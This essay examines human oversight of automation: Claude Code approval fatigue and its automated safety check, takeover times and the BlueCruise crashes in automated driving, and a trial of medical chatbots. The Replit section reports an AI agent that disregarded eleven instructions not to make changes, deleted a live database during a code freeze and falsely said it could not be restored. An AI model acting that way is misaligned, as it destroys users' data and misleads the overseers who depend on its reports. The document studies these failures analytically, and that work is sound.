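Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Experienced users choose to see fewer of these prompts. According to The Decoder, a February 2026 study by Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

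That may well be true, but the figures would look similar if users' judgement had not improved. Someone who has turned off approvals is no longer prompted to accept or refuse each command, so they have to interrupt to stop one. Users who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, perhaps because it made few mistakes on their kind of work.

Even skilled, attentive people can find it hard to judge when to step in. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players whose AI teammates could answer questions on their own until the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on, but 73% of their mutes came later than the best possible moment. That is a harsh standard, since a team has to see some mistakes before it knows which teammate to mute.

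Approval rates are equally hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. To measure attention, researchers have to plant dangerous commands, as the radiology researchers planted wrong suggestions.

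In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews each action before the agent takes it, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. Asking a person to approve everything the check let through would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, at the expense of many interruptions.

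The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so people may do better at work. But the low stakes do not easily explain why testers got worse during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents run longer without interruption. And a useful check has to allow safe commands as well as catch dangerous ones, since blocking every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

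In that experiment, repeated approvals made people pay less attention. People seem to read plans more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users have probably just changed their minds, but they are still reading the plans. A plan describes the user's own goal, which they know something about, whereas they may not understand a command. Ma and colleagues recommend mandatory check-ins, which would probably work better if users reviewed the plan a few times per task instead of approving every command.

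Independent data also show that people object to results more often than they interrupt the agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns but asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts. They asked for corrections just as often when "vibe coding" (relying on the agent to write all the code). Yet vibe coding introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Perhaps users mostly object to faults they can see, such as a broken button, while a security hole may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

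Some developers admit to approving code they do not fully understand. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring more demanding agreed more strongly that they did this. In 59% of answers about what would make them give agents more autonomy, developers wanted firm limits, visible actions or changes they could undo.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code may return to manual approval. This fallback relies on the same person who was missing most of the dangerous commands, although a run of blocks at least warns them that something is unusual. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to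 live systems themselves.

### The Replit database deletion

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's AI agent. Replit lets people create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, a period when Lemkin had declared that nothing should change. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

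The agent had run destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It then incorrectly reported that it could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but a language model's description of its own motives is poor evidence of what caused the failure.

Lemkin could have noticed some of the danger beforehand. He had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, and it kept making them. That was good evidence that his instructions did not restrict what the agent could do. Afterwards, he could have questioned its claim that the data was gone, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that says it covers "any database changes".

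The most important fault, and one harder for a novice to see, was that the app used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr says it had never occurred to them that this was possible. A professional developer would probably have checked, but Replit was selling to people who weren't professionals. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days.

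| Safeguard | Effect in this case | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to change nothing | The agent made changes anyway | That an instruction does not limit the agent's access |
| Separate test and live databases by default | Would have kept the agent away from the live records | Nothing |
| Backup that the user can restore | Made the deletion temporary | That the backup exists and how to use it |
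| Planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything | Would have let Lemkin keep discussing the app safely | When to switch it on |

Separate databases are the best of these for a novice, because they work even if the user has never heard of them. Backups are almost as good, but Lemkin nearly didn't use his because he believed the agent. The restore button should be where the user will see it without asking the agent whether it exists.

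Replit's *Production Databases*, the company's current documentation, says that the agent can't modify the live database. Users can restore that database to an earlier point, and they have seven days to recover a removed one. However, if the agent deletes a column or table from the test database, Replit makes the same change to the live one when the user publishes the app. Users can try the change in a preview first, but they need to know what to look for. A plain warning that publishing will delete, for example, 1,206 email addresses would require much less expertise.

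### Guessing how much the user knows

Another approach is for the software to estimate each user's expertise and adapt to it. It might give novices more explanation and more frequent checks, and experts shorter answers and fewer interruptions. Ma and colleagues suggest something like this because the experts and novices in their study worked in recognizably different ways.

It is hard to choose which signs to use to judge a user's expertise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, began with 1,198 queries that employees sent to a company's AI assistant. Experts' queries were longer and contained more jargon than intermediate users' queries, so the researchers expected novices' queries to be short and plain.

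They then gave people a timed exam about the company's software, let them use the assistant, and analysed data from 13 participants. This time the novices' queries looked more expert than the experts' queries. The novices' queries averaged 20.1 words, compared with 10.8 for experts, and contained 1.97 technical terms, compared with 1.22. A language model that rated the queries from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert) gave the novices an average of 0.67 and the experts 0.44. The novices had copied much of the wording of the exam questions, although the researchers had asked them not to.

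In this study, the assistant adapted to the experience participants reported, so the copied wording did no harm. If it had inferred their experience from their queries, it could have given novices short answers full of jargon when they needed fuller, plainer ones. This could easily happen at work, where people paste in emails, error messages and instructions from their managers.

Correctly adapted answers may still help. Novices' scores rose from 49% to 56% with the adapted assistant and experts' from 68% to 74%, while intermediate users' fell from 56% to 51%. With four or five people in each group, these differences could all be due to chance. When four of the novices later compared answers without time pressure, they found the adapted one more helpful 79% of the time, though the longer explanations had sometimes been a burden during the exam. Li and colleagues therefore suggest letting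 users adjust the answers themselves, which would also let them correct the assistant's wrong guesses.

Watching how people work might be more reliable than counting technical terms, but it can also mislead. In Ma's study, three of the nine participants who pasted the brief into the agent were experts. Ma and colleagues think it is easier to tell whether someone is currently hands-on or hands-off than what kind of person they are. Relying on that distinction seems sensible, because an expert who isn't looking needs a warning as much as a novice does.

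*Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that learns how often to ask for help from the user's past approvals, rejections and corrections. Its developers have not yet tested it in user studies. The agent could mistake a tired user who approves everything for a satisfied one and ask less often, reducing oversight from the person who was already providing the least. Occasionally inserting a harmless test command would help distinguish the two.

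### When the AI declines to advise

An AI can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. This could improve the advice users do receive, but it may also change how they respond to it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions and then tested this with 455 people.

Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, choosing an answer before seeing the AI's response. For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. For the rest, it always gave advice, but on two of those decisions it recommended an alternative that was also good. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. The researchers compared how often the two groups switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received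 advice.

| How participants rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups clearly responded differently, although the small drop among the less confident participants could be chance. The benefit for self-perceived experts seems to have come from preventing a decline in how often they accepted advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI always gave advice, they accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance stayed roughly level.

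People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded when the AI withheld advice, but their actual accuracy on the first answers did not. A system that used measured ability to decide when to withhold advice could therefore choose the wrong people. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they must keep weighing it against their own judgement. Those people did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. However, the researchers estimated that this effect accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference, leaving most of it unexplained.

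In the experiment, the AI declined to give advice at random times, and its silence was compared with advice that was sometimes fairly pointless. A real system that stayed silent when unsure might do better. But it would also give some wrong advice, which could do harm if users had become more willing to accept what it said. Silence also leaves novices to make the difficult decisions alone, so they may need someone else to ask.

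### Does AI narrow or widen skill gaps?

Researchers disagree about whether AI helps less skilled workers catch up or gives skilled workers a bigger lead. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) sets out both views. The best-known evidence for the first view is a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,179 customer service agents. AI raised their productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among the least skilled. Noy and Zhang found that AI also reduced differences in quality among about 444 professionals doing writing tasks.

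An cites a study of 758 management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants who relied on AI for a task beyond its abilities did worse than those who worked unaided. An argues that AI narrows performance gaps on routine tasks with clear standards and plenty of examples in its training data, but widens them on ambiguous tasks, because only experts can define the problem well and tell a good answer from a plausible one.

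This is a sensible way to reconcile the studies, but An acknowledges that few experiments have tested both conditions directly. An's own evidence comes from informally observing 10 to 20 colleagues. The boundary also moves as AI improves, so a task on which only experts could get good results in 2023 may be routine now.

Time may also matter. Ma and colleagues cite research in which AI narrowed differences when people had little time but helped experts more when they had plenty. A novice under pressure can submit the AI's first draft and do fairly well, while an expert needs time to improve on it.

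In Anthropic's data from 2025 and 2026, experts using AI succeeded about twice as often as novices. The data do not show whether AI widened or narrowed the gap, because they do not show how either group would have done without it. If novices would have succeeded 2% of the time alone and experts 30%, AI narrowed a gap of 28 percentage points to less than 20. If the figures would have been 10% and 15%, AI widened the gap. The data are more useful for deciding whom to train. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a company would probably gain more by teaching its beginners the basics of the subject than by training its intermediate users to become experts.

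The answer also depends on what the employer measures. Novices in Ma's study produced more complete notebooks than experts, by about 15 percentage points, so a manager who looked only at completeness would have thought that AI had more than closed the gap. A few questions about how the models worked would have shown that the experts still understood them much better. Ma and colleagues recommend asking such questions when assessing work done with AI. Asking them takes little time compared with finding a mistake after the company has acted on it.

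## Drivers supervising automated cars

Almost any adult can become a driver. Most people pass one test when young and never take another, though their eyesight, reactions and health may change greatly over the next fifty years. People also drive when tired, late or slightly drunk. A car company cannot choose only vigilant customers, and nobody has to practise with new driving software before using it on a motorway.

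The driver of an automated car has much the same job as someone supervising a coding agent, but may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake and correct it.

### Watching the road or waiting for a request

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time and step in without waiting for a warning. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car also monitors the road. The driver may read a book or write emails, but must take over when the car signals them to.

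Level 2 mainly requires sustained attention. Because the car usually drives without trouble, the driver may spend hours watching for a failure that doesn't happen. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of research, from several industries, showing that people are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring. At Level 3, the driver doesn't need to watch, but after a request to take over, they must quickly put down whatever they are holding, look around, work out what is wrong, and steer or brake.

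Drivers can rely on a warning instead of watching the road only if the warning comes early enough. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and another's came 0.47 seconds before. A driver relying on those warnings would have had almost no chance of taking over in time.

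### How long drivers take to respond

Take-over time is how long a driver takes to resume control after an automated car requests it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, criticized researchers for designing around the mean or median time. They also thought too many experiments involved emergencies, even though most requests would be routine, such as at a planned motorway exit.

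In a driving simulator, 26 people took over from an automated car in ordinary traffic, sometimes while reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Reading the newspaper made their responses slower and more variable. Eriksson, one of the researchers, warned that giving drivers only seven seconds for a routine take-over could make them swerve or brake harshly.

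Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so those drivers could surely have taken over faster.

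How long drivers take to resume control depends partly on how the car alerts them. When researchers compared conditions within the same study, a longer deadline added 1.35 seconds on average. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, and a request that drivers could hear or feel saved 1.41 seconds over one that they could only see. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over. The experiments therefore somewhat understate how long drivers would take in everyday use, when they might go for months between requests.

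Means alone are a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, but the data allow a rough estimate. In 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was 1.123 times the median. If the times are lognormal, that ratio implies a standard deviation of √(2 ln 1.123), or 0.48, on the logarithmic scale, close to the 0.5 in the invented alarm example. The table applies this spread to three of the averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

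| Condition | Mean | Estimated median | Estimated 95th percentile | Later than 7 s | Later than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.7 s | 2.4 s | 5.4 s | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Holding a device | 3.6 s | 3.2 s | 7.1 s | 5% | 0.9% |
| Little urgency | 4.0 s | 3.5 s | 7.8 s | 8% | 1.5% |

Very slow responses are probably more common than the bottom row's figures suggest. By those figures, a response as slow as 25.7 seconds should occur about once in 55,000 take-overs, but Eriksson and Stanton saw one in a study of only 26 drivers. Some slow responses in calm conditions are deliberate, since drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

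Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and confirmed that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. They found no agreed typical time that applies across situations. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review that found most research still reported means.

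The evidence on older drivers is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which older drivers took longer to respond and another in which they didn't. They also cite one in which elderly participants preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. Healthy volunteers in their seventies may respond nearly as fast as younger drivers, but people with dementia or poor sight are unlikely to volunteer for a simulator study. Eriksson and Stanton's oldest participant was 52, so their range doesn't cover older drivers.

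Sleep may eventually matter more than age. Drivers who had their eyes closed before a take-over request took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers, although only a few studies tested this. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a simulator with a reclining seat, in which the car sometimes told drivers they could sleep. Drivers then had 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped.

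### Touching the controls and driving well

A driver can grab the wheel in a second or two without knowing what is happening. Some researchers time how long a driver takes to regain control by measuring until the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Liang and colleagues instead measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. They prefer this measure because getting into position seems to be largely a reflex, and some studies found that it takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones.

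Drivers still need time to control the car safely after they take over with a deliberate input. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers gave drivers between 3 and 6 seconds after the take-over before the car reached the limit of what it could handle. Drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions down to the target rate. The studies that recommended a deadline allowed an average of about 2.7 seconds for taking over, plus 6 seconds to spare.

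A short deadline also makes drivers respond quickly but poorly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which people reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7. In another experiment, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. If a manufacturer reports only how quickly drivers touch the wheel, a worse design could look better.

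However, giving drivers more time helps only up to a point. If the request to take over comes too early, the driver may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues want cars to predict each driver's take-over time and add a margin. That is sensible when the car can detect the problem in advance, but when a sensor fails without warning, there is no lead time to adjust.

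### What the car does if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorway-type roads. This version took effect in January 2023. When the car issues a takeover request, it must suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens. This is a good rule, but it doesn't cover handheld phones, which slow drivers' responses more than built-in screens do.

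If the driver doesn't take over, the regulation requires the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Except in a severe failure, the car has to wait at least 10 seconds after the takeover request before starting it. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If a collision is imminent, the car must act without waiting for the driver.

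Ten seconds is long enough for almost everyone in the table, but not for Eriksson and Stanton's slowest responses or the average driver in the countdown experiment. In the least urgent condition, about 150 responses in 10,000 would come after the deadline. The fallback makes these late responses much less serious because the car slows down and the driver can still take over. Without it, nobody would be controlling the moving car.

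The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). At 130 km/h, a car must request a planned handover, such as at the end of a motorway, more than half a kilometre ahead, because it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking gently to a stop. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

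The fallback does little for drivers who respond too quickly. A driver who takes the wheel after 2 seconds, before understanding the situation, switches off the system that might have stopped the car safely. Designers who consider only late responses will overlook these drivers. The fallback also starts only if the car recognizes that it needs help, and it may leave the car stopped in a lane of fast traffic. A stopped car on a motorway is a serious hazard, which is why the provisions on changing lanes added by the 2022 amendment matter.

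### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. It is a Level 2 system, so Ford states in the owner's manual that drivers are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. The NTSB investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before the crashes.

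Ford had good reason to know that the car might not stop for a stationary vehicle. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control ignored vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. The car had a separate automatic emergency braking system, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to react in conditions like those of the crashes. The driver was therefore the only reliable safeguard, and the design relied on a camera on the steering column to keep the driver attentive.

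In San Antonio, Texas, a 44-year-old man was driving at about 75 mph, following directions to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda ahead would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The car alerted him for looking away 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. By the estimates above, most drivers need less than 8 seconds to respond to a request, but he apparently looked up just long enough to clear the alert.

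During the last 5 seconds, the driver looked at the car's screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classified him as attentive because it counted only continuous looks away of more than 5 seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the clock. In principle, someone could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat indefinitely without an alert. They would be looking at the road 4% of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

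In Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman was driving about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. She was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel, but the system recorded her as looking through the windshield. The same error occurred when investigators put another driver in the same position, because the camera could not detect a phone held above the steering column. Stopped cars ahead would have been visible for about 5 seconds at her speed and 7.9 seconds at the limit.

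Both drivers behaved badly, and the NTSB named their failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. An impaired driver doing 72 mph in a work zone could easily have crashed an ordinary car. Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired, in a statement reported by Shepardson for Reuters. But distracted and drunk people will use these systems, and hands-free driving makes distraction easier. The San Antonio driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles and understood the system, so better instructions would probably not have helped him.

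### Better monitoring and tighter limits

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for safety, already requires stricter driver monitoring for its top ratings. The NTSB compared Euro NCAP's requirements with Ford's system.

| What the driver does | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away once for a long time | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
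| Looks away repeatedly | No running total | Detect 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Looks back at the road | 0.2 seconds resets the clock | 2 seconds needed to reset the running total |
| Holds a phone at the top of the wheel | Recorded as watching the road | Detect the phone |

The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that kept a running total would probably have detected his inattention. Another alert might not have kept his eyes on the road, because he had already heard two and gone back to the screen. Alerts are weak if the driver can dismiss them with a glance. After several alerts in a row, a car could disable hands-free driving for the rest of the trip.

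A camera can also detect only where a driver is looking, so someone who stares at the road while thinking about work may pass every test in the table. The NTSB therefore also favours designs that give the driver something to do, such as systems that share the steering and keep the car less precisely in its lane. Drivers notice the imprecision and pay more attention. This addresses boredom directly, but it works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel.

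The NTSB approved of limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways, because this does not rely on drivers to choose suitable roads. Ford's other limits were looser. Hands-free mode worked in work zones, and hands-on mode worked at up to 113 mph on most roads with clear lane markings. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. They could also set the system that follows speed limits to allow 20 mph over the limit, or leave it off.

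The NTSB asked Ford to require both systems during BlueCruise use, with a smaller margin for speeding. It also asked Ford to count repeated glances, detect phones and time its alerts to get drivers' eyes back on the road sooner. Of these measures, the speed limit is probably the most useful for the worst drivers. At 45 mph, the Philadelphia driver would have had almost 3 more seconds to see the stopped cars, and the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help.

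### Do supervised systems reduce crashes?

Manufacturers argue that driver assistance makes driving safer because the software keeps monitoring the road when the driver is tired or looks away. Tesla, for example, has published figures showing that its cars travel farther on average between crashes with driver assistance on than with it off. The comparison is weak because people use these systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

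Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and four in cities, with or without the system. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, the crash rate with it is 1.3 per million miles. If only 30% of the miles driven without it are on motorways, the rate without it is 3.1. The system would appear to cut the crash rate by more than half, only because drivers use it mostly on motorways.

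Manufacturers may also miss some crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum that its staff monitored, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Its cars sent the company a lot of data, but not whether the airbags had gone off. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but the NTSB found that companies differed in how they learned of crashes and how many they reported. A company that collects less information could therefore appear to have a safer car.

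Even a fair comparison would need to separate the effects of automated steering and emergency braking. A car can brake for a hazard while a person steers, so some of the benefit might remain without hands-free driving. A convincing test would compare similar drivers in the same model on the same roads, with and without the hands-free feature, and count crashes the same way for both groups.

There is better evidence that these systems change how people behave. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers were more likely to do other things while using Level 2 automation than while driving manually. In a survey of owners of three manufacturers' cars, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. These findings don't prove that the systems cause more crashes overall, since the software may prevent more crashes than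 the inattention causes. But a manufacturer whose safety case depends on an attentive driver is relying on attention that its own product seems to reduce.

### The rules in 2026

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The warnings must work during both manual driving and partial automation. A separate UN regulation sets minimum safety requirements for driver control assistance systems, which UNECE classes as Level 2.

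Regulators' recent work on Level 3 cars has been mostly administrative. In July 2026 the industry groups OICA and CLEPA proposed in *UN R157* (2026) that manufacturers give more information about how their cars identify local traffic rules, and that national authorities consult each other before approving a car. A UN working party approved an amended version. Britain keeps a list of vehicles it classes as self-driving. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, says that a lane keeping system performs the driving task "instead of the driver" while it is on.

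The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its report in March 2026. The NTSB had asked for one in 2020, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, was still doing research. NHTSA has issued a standard for automatic emergency braking that covers stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night. It had three investigations of BlueCruise open in the spring. Ford said it would take the NTSB's recommendations "under serious consideration", but they cover only new vehicles. Even if Ford adopts them all, owners of older cars could still clear an alert with a 0.2-second glance.

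## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot about chest pain. Unlike drivers, they don't have to pass a test first, so nobody has checked whether they can describe the pain well or judge the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots for health information at least once a month. Their own trial tested how well people do when they use chatbots this way. It also tested the chatbots alone, so it shows roughly where correct answers are lost.

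### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and made each group's demographics similar to the country's. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised each until they agreed on the right course of action. Participants imagined being the patient. They chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition that had influenced their choice. The researchers counted a participant's answer about conditions as correct if it included at least one from a list that four other doctors had compiled.

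The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the site of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each participant completed one or two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. Separately, the researchers gave the full text of every scenario directly to each model.

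| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Chatbot mentioned one to its user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in the user's final answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

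### Where the right answers disappeared

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full text, but in about 69% of conversations with users. Users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So even when a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, the user named one at most half the time. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, but its users named the fewest.

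The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included one, about 47% of the control group's would. One possible reason is that health websites list warning signs, and it is easier to recognize a symptom on a list than to think of mentioning it.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. A list counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the chatbots suggested 2.21 per conversation.

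Chatbot users chose the correct course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been correct 20% of the time. The models alone were correct 56.3% of the time, so someone who followed the model's choice would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

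On their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for deciding where to go for help, because chatbots made no clear difference to that decision. Deciding where to go usually matters more, because a patient who goes to hospital suspecting the wrong illness will see a doctor who can correct the mistake, while one who stays at home may not.

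### What users would have had to know

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. With only 30 conversations, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Seven of the 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the chatbot asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the user never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain, details that a patient may not realize matter to a doctor.

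Users also had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. Across all conversations, only 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions users named at the end. Users therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. To do much better, they would have needed the information they had asked the chatbot for, namely which symptoms separate one illness from another.

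In the most alarming example, which involved bleeding on the brain, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly recommended emergency care, but it advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but the two messages were not medically equivalent, because sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of bleed. The advice to lie down was still bad, because the same symptoms can mean meningitis, which the doctors had also listed as relevant.

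The table sets out the knowledge that would have protected users from each problem, and a change in design that might make it unnecessary.

| Problem | What the user would have had to know | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete first message | Which details a doctor would ask for | The chatbot asks for them before advising |
| Right and wrong suggestions together | Which illness fits the symptoms best, and which is most dangerous | One clear course of action, with the reason for it |
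| Opposite advice for similar descriptions | That the word "suddenly" could change the answer | The chatbot checks a fixed list of danger signs |
| Too much attention to one detail, such as "Saudi Arabia" | That the detail was irrelevant | The chatbot weighs it against the other symptoms |
| An Australian emergency number | The right number for the UK | The app sets the number by location |

Several users mainly asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the chatbot away from other explanations. Two seem to have trusted it because it sounded human, and one of them remarked that it "seemed pretty confident". But in a conversation about kidney stone pain, the user brought Llama 3 back to the right conclusion after it misread the symptoms.

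Satisfaction was a poor guide to how well people did. GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they identified fewer relevant conditions. A developer who relied on user ratings might have thought the product was working well.

### Education and health knowledge

The researchers asked participants about their education, medical expertise, English fluency, internet habits and experience with chatbots. The main article doesn't report how well people did at each level of education or medical knowledge, but it refers readers to supplementary tables for tests of whether these traits distorted the comparison between groups. Even if every group in the trial contained the same share of people with little schooling, a chatbot could still fail them.

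A breakdown would also have been imprecise. If a fifth of participants had low health literacy, they would have given about 120 answers for each chatbot, so a 34% success rate among them would have a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points. To learn how well a chatbot serves this group, researchers should recruit extra participants from it instead of relying on the few in a national sample.

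The sample matched the population on demographics, but everyone in it could use an online research platform. The older people in Goodman-Deane's survey who could not work out what to press on a phone screen would be unlikely to sign up for one. After the trial's main task had begun, 101 people dropped out, at similar rates in all four groups. If those who found the task hardest were most likely to leave, the published scores are slightly too high in every group.

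### Why medical exams did not predict the results

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues chose 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores on them with their users' scores on the scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users' answers to that scenario were correct. Across the scenarios, the two scores were largely unrelated.

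The small number of questions partly explains this. Only six concerned tinnitus, for example, so one lucky guess would have raised that score by 17 percentage points. Such a noisy score could not predict much, even if exams were a good test in principle.

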